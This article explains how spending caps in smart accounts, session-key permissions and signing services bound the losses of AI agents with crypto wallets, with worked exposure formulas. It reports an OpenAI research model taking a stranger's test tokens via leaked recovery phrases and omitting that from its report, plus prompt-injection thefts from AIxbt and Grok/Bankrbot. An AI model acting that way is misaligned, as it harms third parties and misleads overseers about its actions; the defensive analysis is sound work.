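# Using smart contracts to cap the losses of autonomous agents

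## What an agent with a wallet can lose

An autonomous agent is software, today usually a language model with tools, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some agents now control crypto wallets and can trade, tip strangers or buy services. The owner, meaning the person or firm whose money the agent can reach, may lose that money if the agent makes a mistake, or if someone manipulates it or steals its signing key. A partial remedy is a spending cap, which is code that blocks transfers above a set amount, whatever the agent decides. A cap's usefulness depends on how much the agent could lose without one, which is easy to misjudge.

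On 22 February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot with its own X account, tried to tip a stranger who said his uncle had tetanus, and instead sent him its entire holding of one cryptocurrency. In a post reproduced by the crypto news site ForkLog, the bot put the intended tip at four dollars and the loss at a quarter of a million. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the bot's maker, pashpashpash, put the intended tip at about $300 and the loss at roughly $450,000. Neither loss figure is a sale price. The stranger received about 52 million tokens, roughly five percent of the supply of a coin that was a few days old, and probably could not have sold them at the quoted rate.

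The maker had started the bot with a wallet of $50,000 and access to trading protocols. Strangers then created a coin in its name, LOBSTAR, and gave the bot's wallet five percent of the supply. The bot began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged online. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the maker had to start a new one. The bot recovered the routine from the logs of its old conversations, but it had never recorded in a file that it already held 52 million tokens, so it didn't know about them. It bought $300 worth, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

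Finder, a comparison site, later described the accident as a system misreading a plain-language instruction. The maker's account is more specific and mentions no misread instruction, exploit or attacker. Finder also reports that the bot's instructions included the words "make no mistakes", but a rule in a prompt cannot stop a transfer.

What makes the case useful is the gap between the $50,000 that went in and the several hundred thousand that went out. An owner who reasoned "I can lose at most what I deposit" would have been wrong, since anybody can send tokens to a wallet and the agent can send them on. (The maker came out ahead, oddly. The publicity drove trading in LOBSTAR, the fees flowed to the bot's wallet, and by the end of the day it held over $300,000.)

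### How the money moves

Anyone who has an ordinary wallet's private key, a long secret number used to sign transactions, can spend what the wallet holds. The Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts* describes the basic type of account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys". The network checks that a signature is valid, but not whether the signer was entitled to make it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an agent that used such a key to spend tokens it had not been given. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, and gave it no funds. The model failed to obtain free test tokens, so it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases (lists of words that unlock an account), found one that held tokens, and used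 them to pay its fees. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only in a September audit. The tokens had almost no cash value, but the same steps would have worked on an account that held real money.

A token is a unit that a blockchain records against an address. LOBSTAR was a token whose price depended on what buyers would pay at the time. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency. USDC, or USD Coin, tracks the US dollar, so a limit of 500 USDC is roughly a limit of 500 dollars.

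On Ethereum, a token like USDC is run by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when somebody calls it. The USDC contract records balances and updates them when it receives a validly signed instruction. Other contracts hold money and pay it out when their conditions are met. Contracts can use only the data in the call and the records on the blockchain, unless a service supplies other information.

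Each transaction has a fee, which Ethereum calculates in units of computation, called gas, and collects in its own currency, ether. MetaMask's *Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?* explains that the fee is due even if the transaction fails, because the network's validators have still done the work. If the network has to run a transfer before a cap can refuse it, someone still pays the fee, and an agent that keeps retrying a refused payment can use up its ether without spending any USDC.

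A sender cannot take back a confirmed transfer. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, attribute this to the blockchain's design, in which thousands of computers each hold a copy of the ledger. Once enough of them have accepted an entry, nobody can erase it, and there is no bank to ask for a reversal. However, Marino and Juels also note that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds at particular addresses and that Ethereum's users have rolled the chain back at least once. The sender has neither power and can only ask the recipient, the issuer or a court for help.

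If holding a key gives total control and payments are final, giving that key to an agent is a poor idea. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that agents instead need delegated authority, with limits on amount, time, assets and counterparties. Smart accounts and session keys provide this. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract, so its code can check rules before it moves money. Ethereum developers build smart accounts under the ERC-4337 and EIP-7702 standards. A session key is a temporary signing key that the owner gives the agent while keeping the main key. It comes with a permission, which is a record of what the key may do. When the agent signs a payment request with the session key, the smart account checks that the permission has not expired, that it covers the token and recipient, and that the amount fits within the remaining allowance. The money moves only if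 every check passes; otherwise, the transaction fails.

A firm might keep 20,000 USDC in a smart account and have an agent buy data and computing with a session key that can spend at most 500 USDC a day. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni et al., 2026) describes agents as increasingly paying for both through protocols such as x402, which lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, and AP2, an open protocol for agent payments. Without the daily limit, one bad transaction could take all 20,000 USDC. If the agent instead pays the wrong party the full allowance each day from Friday to Sunday, the firm loses 1,500 USDC, and emptying the account would take forty days.

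### Four kinds of exposure

The 1,500 is the exposure, meaning the most that the owner or others can lose through the agent before someone stops it. A daily cap limits only the rate of loss, so the total depends on how soon someone notices and stops the agent. The figure also covers only one of at least four ways an agent can cause losses: it can send money away, lose value in trades or debts, make promises and run up bills off-chain, or harm other people.

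Of the things an agent can lose, a contract can best monitor the money it sends, because the transaction includes the token, the amount and the receiving address, and a rule can test each of them. The test is the same whatever caused the bad payment. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent that an attacker tricked with injected commands into sending away about $100,000 worth of ether. A cap in the wallet's own code would have treated that transfer the same way as Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The cap does have to apply to the right token. Lobstar Wilde thought of its tips in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but lost LOBSTAR, so a cap that counted only SOL would have let the transfer through.

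The contract also cannot check what a payment is for. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines purchases in which a commerce protocol specifies a merchant, an order, an amount and a payment processor, and the agent's wallet then signs a stablecoin payment. The token contract enforces only the fields the wallet signed. The paper calls the difference between what the protocol specifies and what the contract enforces the authority gap. It derives the gap for 12 ways of authorising a payment, and all 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contract code matched the derivation. A wallet can narrow the gap by committing to the order's terms inside the nonce, a value the signature already covers, which ties the payment to that order. Even then, nothing on the chain shows whether the data the firm bought was any good, and a payment of 40 USDC for an empty file is recorded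 like any other payment to a permitted address.

Trades are harder, because the wallet receives another asset in return for the money it sends. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's transactions before it signs them, distinguishes outflow, the value of the assets that leave the wallet, from loss, which is outflow minus the value of what comes in. If the purchasing agent could also trade and swapped 500 USDC for tokens worth 470, the outflow would be 500 and the loss 30. Under a limit on outflow, that swap would use up the whole day's allowance. A limit on the loss in each trade would allow the swap as an ordinary trading cost, but it would also allow the next one, and sixteen such swaps lose 480 USDC. The proposal therefore combines a test for each transaction with a budget for the whole session. It also subtracts payments to approved payees from both outflow and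 loss, which is sensible for a firm that has bills to pay, but it means that an inflated invoice from an approved supplier does not count as a loss.

To compute a loss, a contract needs prices, which it has to get from a price oracle, a source that reports outside prices to it. Debts are a further difficulty because borrowing tokens raises the wallet's balance, so a rule that checks only outgoing transfers misses them. A contract can read a debt to a lending program on the same chain, but only if the rule's author included that check. A contract can therefore detect some of the value lost in trades and debts, and how much depends on its design.

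An agent's off-chain promises and bills may not be visible until someone asks for payment, and sometimes not even then. On the day of its accident, Lobstar Wilde was also offering strangers $500 each for tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for thirty minutes without a phone. It turned down three people because it judged their submissions to be fake. If one of them had done the task honestly, he would have had a grievance over $500 that no wallet rule had registered, since a refusal to pay leaves no trace on a chain. The firm's agent could create a similar off-chain obligation with one click by accepting a twelve-month computing contract at $3,000 a month. The cap would limit payments to 500 USDC a day, but the firm might still owe the rest.

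Some of these bills can be limited elsewhere. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor outside the model that counts calls to paid services and halts the agent when it goes over budget. The monitor checks usage after each action, so a single expensive call can exceed the budget before the agent is halted. It also counts only what passes through it, which would not include a contract the agent agreed to by email.

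An agent can harm other people without transferring anything from its owner's account, as the OpenAI model did when it paid its fees from a stranger's wallet. Even a cap of zero on an OpenAI account would not have prevented the stranger's loss, because the tokens came from an account the cap did not cover. The owner's contract can read such a transaction, as anyone can, but cannot block it.

### The argument about new kinds of harm

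Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with harm to others. Their position paper argues that crypto gives AI agents ways of doing damage that ordinary money does not. Agents make mistakes, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and operate at a scale people cannot match. Blockchains add payments that no institution can halt, records that no one can alter, addresses without names, and contracts that pay out even if the parties don't trust each other. Marino and Juels derive three dangers from this combination.

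- *Autonomy* is the difficulty of stopping or undoing what the agent does. A bank can freeze an account, but a harmful contract may go on taking people's money after its author has gone.
- *Anonymity* is the difficulty of tracing an address to an agent, or even of telling that an agent and not a person is behind it.
- *Automaticity* is the pull of guaranteed payment. People who would never trust an unknown agent may still work for it if a contract holds the fee and releases it on delivery.

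In one example, an operator tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that wallets make agents autonomous. It argues that a wallet lets an agent transact without human approval, which is automation rather than autonomy, that programs have long had access to conventional finance too, and that whoever runs the servers can switch the agent off. The disagreement is partly about the word "autonomy", which Marino and Juels use for the inability of outsiders to stop the harm. In their sense, a contract that outlives its author is a problem even if the author was easy to shut down. The survey's point does hold for the firm with the purchasing agent, because the firm runs the agent and can stop further payments and purchases by turning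 it off, though it may still owe money on whatever the agent had already agreed to.

Marino and Juels concede that crypto-to-cash exchanges can identify their customers, that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and that some contracts have built-in escape hatches. They also acknowledge that critics may see the harms they describe as familiar blockchain harms with a new perpetrator, but answer that agents' scale and unreliability make the combination of agents and blockchains new. That may be right, but the paper offers no measurements to settle it. Its pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and the real incidents it cites (Lobstar Wilde, AIxbt, and an agent at Alibaba that began mining crypto unprompted) show that agents err, fall for attacks and misbehave, but not how often or how much damage they do.

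The paper also doesn't show how much a spending cap would help. It mentions limits on funding and spending once, in a list of safeguards for researchers to explore, and tests none of them. Its own example suggests that a cap's effect will depend on the kind of exposure. A cap would have stopped most of what Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt sent away. It would do little about the pyramid scheme, because an agent can publish a contract for roughly the transaction fee, and the amount victims then pay in doesn't depend on what the agent spent.

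## Choosing where the cap is enforced

Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent caps spending at 500 USDC a day, and the agent tries to pay 600 USDC for a dataset. Whether the payment goes through depends on where the firm has put the cap. The firm could write it into the agent's instructions, give the agent a separate wallet holding only 500 USDC, or have a smart account check each payment on the blockchain. It could also use a signing service, a company that holds the key and checks the firm's rules on its own computers before signing.

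### The agent's instructions

The easiest option is to state the cap in the prompt, for example "never spend more than 500 USDC a day". If the agent holds an ordinary private key, the cap depends entirely on the model following that instruction. If the model miscounts, or accepts a supplier's claim to be exempt, it can sign for 600 USDC, and the network will accept the payment because the signature is valid. The firm therefore has to trust the model and everything the model reads.

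Models can also overrun a stated budget without any attacker. *Agent Contracts* cites earlier research in which language models often exceeded token budgets in their prompts when the budgets were tight, and it classes such prompts as best-effort. (Tokens here are units of text that a model processes, not money, so the finding carries over only loosely.)

An attacker can cause large losses. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), someone used a Morse code prompt posted on X to get two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The summary is AI-generated, so some details may be wrong. A written rule about suspicious requests could have prevented this only if the owner had anticipated prompts in Morse code.

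Telling the agent about the cap is still useful, because an agent that knows the limit can ask its owner about a 600 USDC purchase instead of repeatedly submitting a payment that will be refused.

### A separate wallet

The firm could instead put 500 USDC in the agent's own wallet and keep the other 19,500 out of its reach. If the agent signs a payment of 600, the USDC contract rejects it because the balance is too small. The firm has to trust only the token contract, which it already trusts by holding USDC, and its own discipline in refilling the wallet.

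A wallet's balance also limits what a thief who has the key can take. In 2026 the key to the wallet of an agent called Owockibot leaked, and the loss was about $2,100 because the wallet held little money.

A balance limits total spending, so the firm has to refill the wallet each day to create a daily cap. If it tops the wallet up *to* 500 USDC each morning, the 600 USDC payment always fails. If it adds 500 USDC each morning regardless of what is left, a day without purchases leaves 1,000 USDC in the wallet the next morning, and the payment goes through. Automatic refills also keep supplying a thief until somebody turns them off. Strangers can also send tokens to the wallet and raise the amount at risk, as Lobstar Wilde's maker discovered.

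### A smart account

The firm can keep all 20,000 USDC in one smart account and give the agent a session key limited to 500 a day. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes how this works under ERC-4337. If the agent tries to pay 600, it signs a payment request, which a relay service called a bundler passes to a shared contract called the entry point. The entry point then calls the smart account's own code, which rejects the request because 600 exceeds the remaining allowance of 500.

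When a smart contract enforces the cap, neither the agent nor a company's server can override it. The firm must still trust that the code is correct, and trust whoever can change the code or the permission. It also depends on the bundler to deliver payments. A faulty bundler can delay or drop a payment, but it cannot raise the cap.

Zhang and colleagues describe two simpler on-chain versions. An intermediary contract lets an agent call only certain functions, and a token approval lets another address withdraw up to a stated amount. If the firm approved the agent's address for 500 USDC, the token contract would reject a withdrawal of 600. However, an ordinary approval doesn't refill each day, so it suits a single job better than a daily budget.

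A smart account can enforce rules that track cumulative spending. Zhang and colleagues include such rules in their own classification, so their objection that authorisation rules check transactions one at a time and miss cumulative spending is too strong as a general claim. It does apply to a cap on each transaction, because the agent could split the 600 USDC payment into two of 300. It also applies when a firm runs several agents. Ten agents with separate allowances of 500 a day can spend 5,000 a day between them unless the account also enforces a joint limit.

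### A signing service

An agent that uses a signing service doesn't hold the key. It asks the service to sign each payment, and the service signs only if the customer's rules allow it. Fireblocks, one such service, lets customers set a maximum per payment, an hourly or daily total, a list of permitted recipients, and an amount above which a person must approve the payment in a mobile app. With a daily total of 500 USDC, Fireblocks would reject the request for 600 and no transaction would reach the blockchain. Fireblocks says the rules hold even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent, which follows from the design as long as the attacker can't also change the rules.

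But the firm has to set the rules. Fireblocks also supplies software that lets an agent pay for web services through x402, and it warns that this software "enforces no spending limit of its own". By default the software checks that the balance covers the price. If the firm puts all 20,000 USDC into the agent's Fireblocks account and sets no rule, the agent can pay the 600, or 6,000 if a seller quotes that. Fireblocks therefore advises customers to keep the balance small, refill it on a schedule and give each agent its own account. This combines a signing service with a separate wallet, so if the firm gets either the rule or the funding wrong, the other still limits the loss.

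Circle, which issues USDC, has a stricter default. If the customer sets no limit, an agent wallet can move only 100 USDC a month. To change this, the customer sets caps per transaction, day, week and month, and confirms them with a code that Circle sends by email. With a daily cap of 500 USDC, Circle would reject the 600 USDC payment.

Circle's limits have gaps that matter for this choice:

- They count only USDC and EURC, a stablecoin that tracks the euro. A transfer like Lobstar Wilde's, in some other token, would not use up any of the allowance.
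- They don't restrict which contracts the agent calls. Circle recommends adding a list of permitted contracts, separately for each blockchain the agent uses.
- They cover only requests sent through Circle. If the agent approved a trading contract for 1,000 USDC before the firm set the limit, that contract can still withdraw 600 without asking Circle. A smart account's checks on the agent's requests miss such a withdrawal too, because the trading contract deals directly with the token contract.

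The firm also has to trust the signing company to apply the rules, protect the keys and stay online. An incident at Bankr illustrates the risk of depending on one company. Bankr is a trading service that carries out plain-language instructions and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes Bankr's announcement of 19 May 2026 that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, though nobody had confirmed the total.

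The cause of the Bankr losses is unsettled, and the value of a cap enforced by the service depends on it. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot to push through transactions. If so, a limit on what the service would sign could have reduced the losses. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. In that case the attacker could have signed payments without the service, so its limits would have made no difference.

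Bankr responded by halting all swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to repay the losses. A company can do both of these things quickly, and an owner relying only on a contract may have nobody to ask for a refund. But the halt also stopped customers whose wallets the attacker had not touched. (Smart accounts don't remove the danger of a shared failure altogether, since many accounts may run the same faulty code.)

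### Speed, privacy and flexibility

Anyone can see the payments on a public blockchain, whichever option the firm chooses. The options differ in how much they slow payments, who can see the limits, and what kinds of rules they allow.

| Where the rule sits | Speed | Privacy of the limit | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No added delay | Private unless the agent reveals it | Any rule the owner can express, but the agent may break it |
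| Separate wallet | No added delay until the money runs out | Balance and refills are public | A total only, with no control over recipients |
| Smart account | Extra computation, and so a higher fee, on each payment | Generally public | Rules that code can test with data available on the chain |
| Signing service | One more request per payment, and a wait if a person must approve | Hidden from the public but visible to the company | Amounts, recipients and human approval |

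A smart account makes the agent's spending cap public, which can raise the prices the agent pays. A supplier who sees that the agent may spend 500 USDC a day has a reason to quote 499. Zhang and colleagues add that the payment history reveals counterparties and timing, which may let a competitor work out what the agent is doing. A signing service hides the cap from the supplier, but the payment history remains public.

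### Combining on-chain limits with off-chain judgement

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues for dividing the rules between the blockchain and off-chain systems. Hard limits on amounts, assets, recipients and times should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, so they hold even if the software running the agent misbehaves. Rules that need interpretation should stay off-chain, because contracts are rigid, expensive to run and often too public for a firm's internal policies. Off-chain systems can also keep records of each decision and pass doubtful cases to a person.

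Suppose the agent requests a payment of 450 USDC to an approved supplier for data the firm already owns. The smart account would allow the payment because the amount and recipient are acceptable. An off-chain check with access to the firm's purchase records could stop it. If someone manipulated the off-chain check into approving 600 USDC, the smart account would still block the payment. The best argument for the split is that a mistake in the off-chain judgement can't lose more than the hard limit allows.

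The split works only if both rules apply to the same key. If the signing service holds the owner's main key, it may be able to bypass the smart account's limit. If the agent holds the session key, it can skip the off-chain check. The firm should therefore have the service hold the session key, so that the agent must ask the service to sign each payment and the service cannot move more than 500 USDC a day. This is somewhat inconvenient, because a genuine 600 USDC purchase then requires a change to the on-chain permission even when everyone at the firm agrees to it.

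*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a way to connect the off-chain decision to the signature. The agent first describes the intended transaction in a standard format. A policy engine checks the description and, if it approves, signs a record containing an expiry time and a hash of the description, a short value that changes if anyone edits the text. The system that holds the key signs the transaction only if the record is genuine and unexpired and the hash matches the transaction's description. An approval for a payment of 450 USDC could therefore not be used for a payment of 600 USDC.

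The same survey ranks systems by the controls they have:

- **Level 0:** the agent has direct access to a private key and can sign anything.
- **Level 1:** a smart account limits the agent's spending and the contracts and functions it can call.
- **Level 2:** an off-chain policy engine also vets each transaction, and the system simulates the transaction before signing.
- **Level 3:** secure hardware holds the key, or several parties share the power to sign, and high-value actions need approval from more than one party.

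Alqithami presents each level as reducing the maximum loss if an attacker compromises the system. That is doubtful for the step from level 1 to level 2. Simulation and anomaly detection may stop some bad payments below the cap, but an attacker who gets past them can still take up to the smart account's limit. The levels also don't depend on how much money is at stake. An agent with the private key to a wallet holding 500 USDC is at level 0, yet it can lose less than a level 3 agent with a generous allowance. The survey's sample settings for a conservative trading agent allow $50,000 a day.

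Extra checks also take time. The sample settings for an active trading agent turn off mandatory simulation and set a target response time of 100 milliseconds. With these settings, the agent would not meet level 2. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to a firm buying datasets, so the case for checking first is much stronger there.

A wallet that supports a standard for agents doesn't necessarily have any of these controls. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, as including spending limits. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes it as a standard for agents' identity, reputation and validation, and Zhang and colleagues also group it with identity systems. An owner shouldn't count on ERC-8004 to provide a cap, and should look for the limit in the code that controls the wallet.

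### Computing and API bills

None of the wallet rules covers a service that bills the firm later. If the agent pays for each request from its wallet through x402, the wallet's cap applies. But if it uses a key to the service's API, the connection through which programs make requests, the provider may add each request to the firm's monthly bill.

*Agent Contracts* repeats a second-hand report that a team's research system ran up a $47,000 API bill in late 2025. Two of its four agents had spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the system had no budget limit. Even a wallet cap of zero would not have stopped the spending, because the API calls were not paid for from a wallet.

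This kind of limit usually sits in the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to models and tools. The monitor in *Agent Contracts* works there. It checks usage only after each call, so in one experiment an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

Limiting the cost of each call limits the overrun. If the firm sets a computing budget of $500 and no single call can cost more than $120, an agent making one call at a time can spend just under $620 before the monitor stops it. To keep the total within $500, the monitor would have to refuse any call that could cost more than the money left.

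*Agent Contracts* also tested limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Runs with limits used an average of 3,461 tokens, against 34,606 without, a reduction of 90 percent. The success rate fell from 60 to 52.9 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 could easily miss a real drop of that size.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a hard budget. The limited agents had a ceiling of 50,000 tokens, but they also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. Since their average use was so far below the ceiling, the fewer rounds and the prompts probably account for much of the saving. Limiting rounds may therefore be as useful to the owner as limiting tokens, particularly against agents that keep creating work for each other.

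Dividing a budget among several agents raises a similar problem. In another experiment, a coordinating program split a total budget among three agents, and in all 50 trials the shares added up to no more than the total. The program divided the budget correctly, but agents could still exceed their shares, as the agent that used 56,000 tokens did in one of those trials. A company that wants a hard ceiling has to leave room for such overruns when it sets the shares, and keep the monitor and the API key where the agents cannot get around them.

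## Setting the amount, the period and the recipients

If the firm chooses a smart account, it must write the permission for the agent's session key. Besides setting a limit, such as 500 USDC a day, it must decide when the day begins, whether an unused allowance carries over, who may receive the money and when the permission ends. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and MetaMask, a wallet maker, both publish contracts that enforce such permissions, but their designs differ in ways that change how much the firm can lose.

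### The fields of a Coinbase permission

Coinbase's design uses one shared contract, the Spend Permission Manager. Cantina's *spend-permissions* (2024), the brief for a contest to find bugs in the code, explains that a smart account adds the manager as one of its owners, which lets the manager move the account's tokens. The firm then signs a permission. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* (Base is Coinbase's blockchain) defines the permission's fields, and the right-hand column shows what the firm might enter.

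| Field | Meaning | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| account | The smart account that pays | The account with 20,000 USDC |
| spender | The only address that can use the permission | The address of the agent's session key |
| token | The one token the permission covers | USDC |
| allowance | The most the spender can take in each period | 500,000,000 units, or 500 USDC |
| period | The reset period, in seconds | 86,400, or one day |
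| start | When the permission begins to work | Midnight UTC on 1 November |
| end | When it stops working | Midnight UTC on 1 December |
| salt | An arbitrary number that distinguishes otherwise identical permissions | Any number |

A ninth field, extraData, holds anything else an app wants to attach.

The allowance is the easiest field to get badly wrong, because it is set in the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 500 USDC is 500 million units. Many other tokens have eighteen. Sample code in MetaMask's *Caveats reference* enters one such token as a 1 followed by eighteen zeros, and an owner who copied that number into a USDC permission would allow a trillion USDC a day. A permission's description can also misstate the limit. In a sample in MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions*, the description mentions a transfer of 1 USDC, but the contract enforces the limit set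 in the code, which is 10 USDC a day.

No field sets a lifetime total, so the total depends on the end date. With thirty daily periods of 500 USDC, the agent can take at most 15,000 USDC under this permission. If the firm set the end an hour later, it would add a thirty-first period with a full allowance. The sample end date in Coinbase's technical reference is the largest number the field can hold, almost nine million years in the future. If an owner keeps that date, only the balance caps what the agent can take over the permission's lifetime.

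To withdraw money, the agent calls the manager's "spend" function with the permission and an amount. Base's *Spend Permissions* and the guide that accompanies the code, Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* (2024), describe what has to hold before the money moves:

1. The caller must be the spender named in the permission.
2. The owner must have approved this exact permission and not revoked it. The contract identifies a permission by a hash of its fields, so an agent that changes 500 to 5,000 presents a permission that nobody approved.
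3. The current time must be no earlier than the start, and before the end.
4. The amount, added to what the spender has already taken in the current period, must not exceed the allowance. If the agent has taken 420 USDC today, a request for 80 passes and a request for 100 fails.

The manager then adds the amount to the period's running total and has the smart account send the tokens to the spender, which is the agent's own address. The agent pays its suppliers from there, and no field in the table names a supplier. The permission is narrow because the manager can only make the smart account transfer tokens, but the agent can use the tokens in any way once they reach its address.

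### Conditions on a MetaMask delegation

By default, a MetaMask permission, called a delegation, lets the agent's key do anything the account can do. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* describes this authority as "infinite and unbounded". The owner limits it by attaching conditions, called caveats, and a separate contract enforces each one.

To set a daily limit, the firm attaches a condition that states the token, the amount, the length of the period and when the first period starts. It can add other conditions, such as a limit on how many times the agent may use the delegation. To pay a supplier, the agent submits the signed delegation along with the transfer the account should make. A contract called the Delegation Manager checks the signature and calls the enforcing contracts, which can run tests before and after the transfer. For example, they might compare the amount with the remaining allowance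 beforehand and check how far the account's balance has fallen afterwards. If any test fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, so adding a condition can only make a delegation more restrictive.

Here the money goes straight from the smart account to the supplier, so no pool of withdrawn money builds up at the agent's address.

This flexibility means an owner can forget a condition. MetaMask's daily limit has a start time but no end time, so a firm that wants the delegation to expire on 1 December has to attach a time condition as well. In *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025*, Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze (2025) reviewed a version that sets limits for several tokens at once. Their firm, Consensys Diligence (2025), listed a missing deadline in the periodic allowance code as a minor finding, which MetaMask acknowledged but did not mark as fixed.

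Delegations also let an agent pass part of its permission to a sub-agent. In MetaMask's *Create a redelegation*, for example, Alice lets Bob spend 10 of her USDC, and Bob lets Carol spend 5 of those. Carol's delegation inherits every restriction on Bob's, and Bob can add restrictions but can't remove any. In an earlier edition, an app passes a user's permission to an agent that makes swaps.

Suppose the purchasing agent lets each of two sub-agents spend up to 300 USDC a day. Their limits add up to 600, but each payment must also satisfy the firm's original condition, which caps the three agents' combined spending at 500. If one sub-agent spends its 300, the other sub-agent and the purchasing agent have 200 left between them. The firm's maximum loss stays the same, but the chance of a loss probably rises because there are now three keys to steal and three programs that can make mistakes.

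A Coinbase permission names a single spender. An agent with such a permission can still fund a sub-agent by withdrawing USDC and sending it on, but the manager has no control over the money after that.

### How the allowance becomes available again

A fixed total never resets. In the example in MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes*, Bob may spend 10 USDC in one transaction or several, and the permission is used up once he has spent the full amount.

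With a resetting period, the running total returns to zero at the start of each period. MetaMask's and Coinbase's daily limits both work this way. MetaMask states that unused allowance does not carry over, so an agent that buys nothing on Monday still has only 500 USDC to spend on Tuesday. Coinbase calculates the remaining allowance as the period's allowance minus what the spender has taken in that period.

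A sliding window would instead add up the payments of the past 24 hours whenever the agent tried to make a new one. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, which names agents' spending limits as one use of the design, says that its time settings allow "rolling windows", but these are not sliding windows. The contract stores only the start, end and running total of a period, so after midnight it has no record of whether the agent spent yesterday's 500 USDC in the morning or at 23:59. A sliding window would need the time and amount of each recent payment, and the extra storage would cost more in fees. An owner who wanted one could write it as a custom condition for a MetaMask delegation.

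A stream makes money available second by second. The owner sets an initial amount, a rate and a maximum. For 500 USDC a day, the rate is 5,787 units a second, which comes to 499.9968 USDC. The maximum limits the total that the stream will ever release, not the amount that can build up unspent. If the agent is idle for 30 days, 15,000 USDC becomes available to whoever has its key. Setting the maximum to 500 USDC doesn't solve this, because the stream would stop for good after releasing that amount. A stream suits somebody who draws the money continuously, such as a contractor paid by the hour, but it suits a purchasing agent badly because purchases are irregular.

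The purchasing agent could use an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum of 500 USDC. This too would need a custom condition if the chosen wallet didn't offer it.

### The most that can go before someone stops it

Let A be the allowance, P the reset period, and D the time from the first bad payment until the revocation takes effect. D includes the time needed to notice the problem, find the person with the owner's key and get the revocation onto the blockchain. Assume that the agent has spent nothing in the current period and that a thief with the agent's key takes each allowance as soon as it becomes available.

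The worst moment for the theft to begin is just before a reset. The thief takes A, and then takes A again at every reset that falls within D. A stretch of time that begins just before a reset contains ⌈D/P⌉ resets, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The most that the thief can take is therefore

A × (⌈D/P⌉ + 1),

or the account's balance, or what remains of any lifetime cap, if either is smaller.

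With a limit of 500 USDC a day and a detection time of 36 hours, D/P is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so the firm can lose 500 × (2 + 1) = 1,500 USDC. This happens if the thief takes 500 at 23:59 on Monday, 500 at midnight and 500 at the next midnight, and the firm revokes the permission at 11:59 on Wednesday. If the theft begins at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the firm can lose 2,000 USDC.

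The extra period in the formula matters most to owners who react quickly. A firm that revokes the permission within ten minutes can still lose 1,000 USDC, because the ten minutes may include midnight. Once the firm can detect a problem in less than a day, it can lower this worst case only by reducing the allowance or shortening the period. A thief can deliberately steal just before and after midnight, since the blockchain shows when the permission resets. By contrast, a malfunctioning agent that starts wasting the full allowance at a random time of day and runs for 36 hours reaches a third day half the time, so the average loss is 1,250 USDC.

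The length of the period greatly affects the possible loss, even when the average spending allowed stays the same. If a theft is detected after 36 hours, the thief can take up to 7,000 USDC under a limit of 3,500 a week. A limit of 15,000 per 30 days would allow 30,000, so the thief could empty the account of its 20,000. A limit of 125 every six hours reduces the possible loss to 875, and an hourly limit of about 21 reduces it to roughly 770. But a short period also limits the size of a purchase. An agent that can spend 21 USDC an hour can't buy a dataset for 40, however long it waits.

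The same reasoning gives the maximum loss for the other ways of counting, again with detection after 36 hours:

| Rule | Maximum loss in USDC | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 500 | 500 | The allowance never returns |
| Sliding window, 500 in any 24 hours | 1,000 | 500 at once and 500 a day later |
| Steady refill, ceiling of 500 | 1,250 | 500 at once and 750 as it refills |
| Reset to 500 every day | 1,500 | 500 just before midnight and 500 at each of two midnights |
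| Stream of 500 a day after 30 idle days | 15,750 | 15,000 built up and 750 more during the theft |

The figure for the stream assumes an initial amount of zero and a lifetime maximum above 15,750 USDC. The loss falls to 750 USDC if the agent has drawn everything available up to the moment of the theft, so the size of the loss depends on how much the agent has already drawn.

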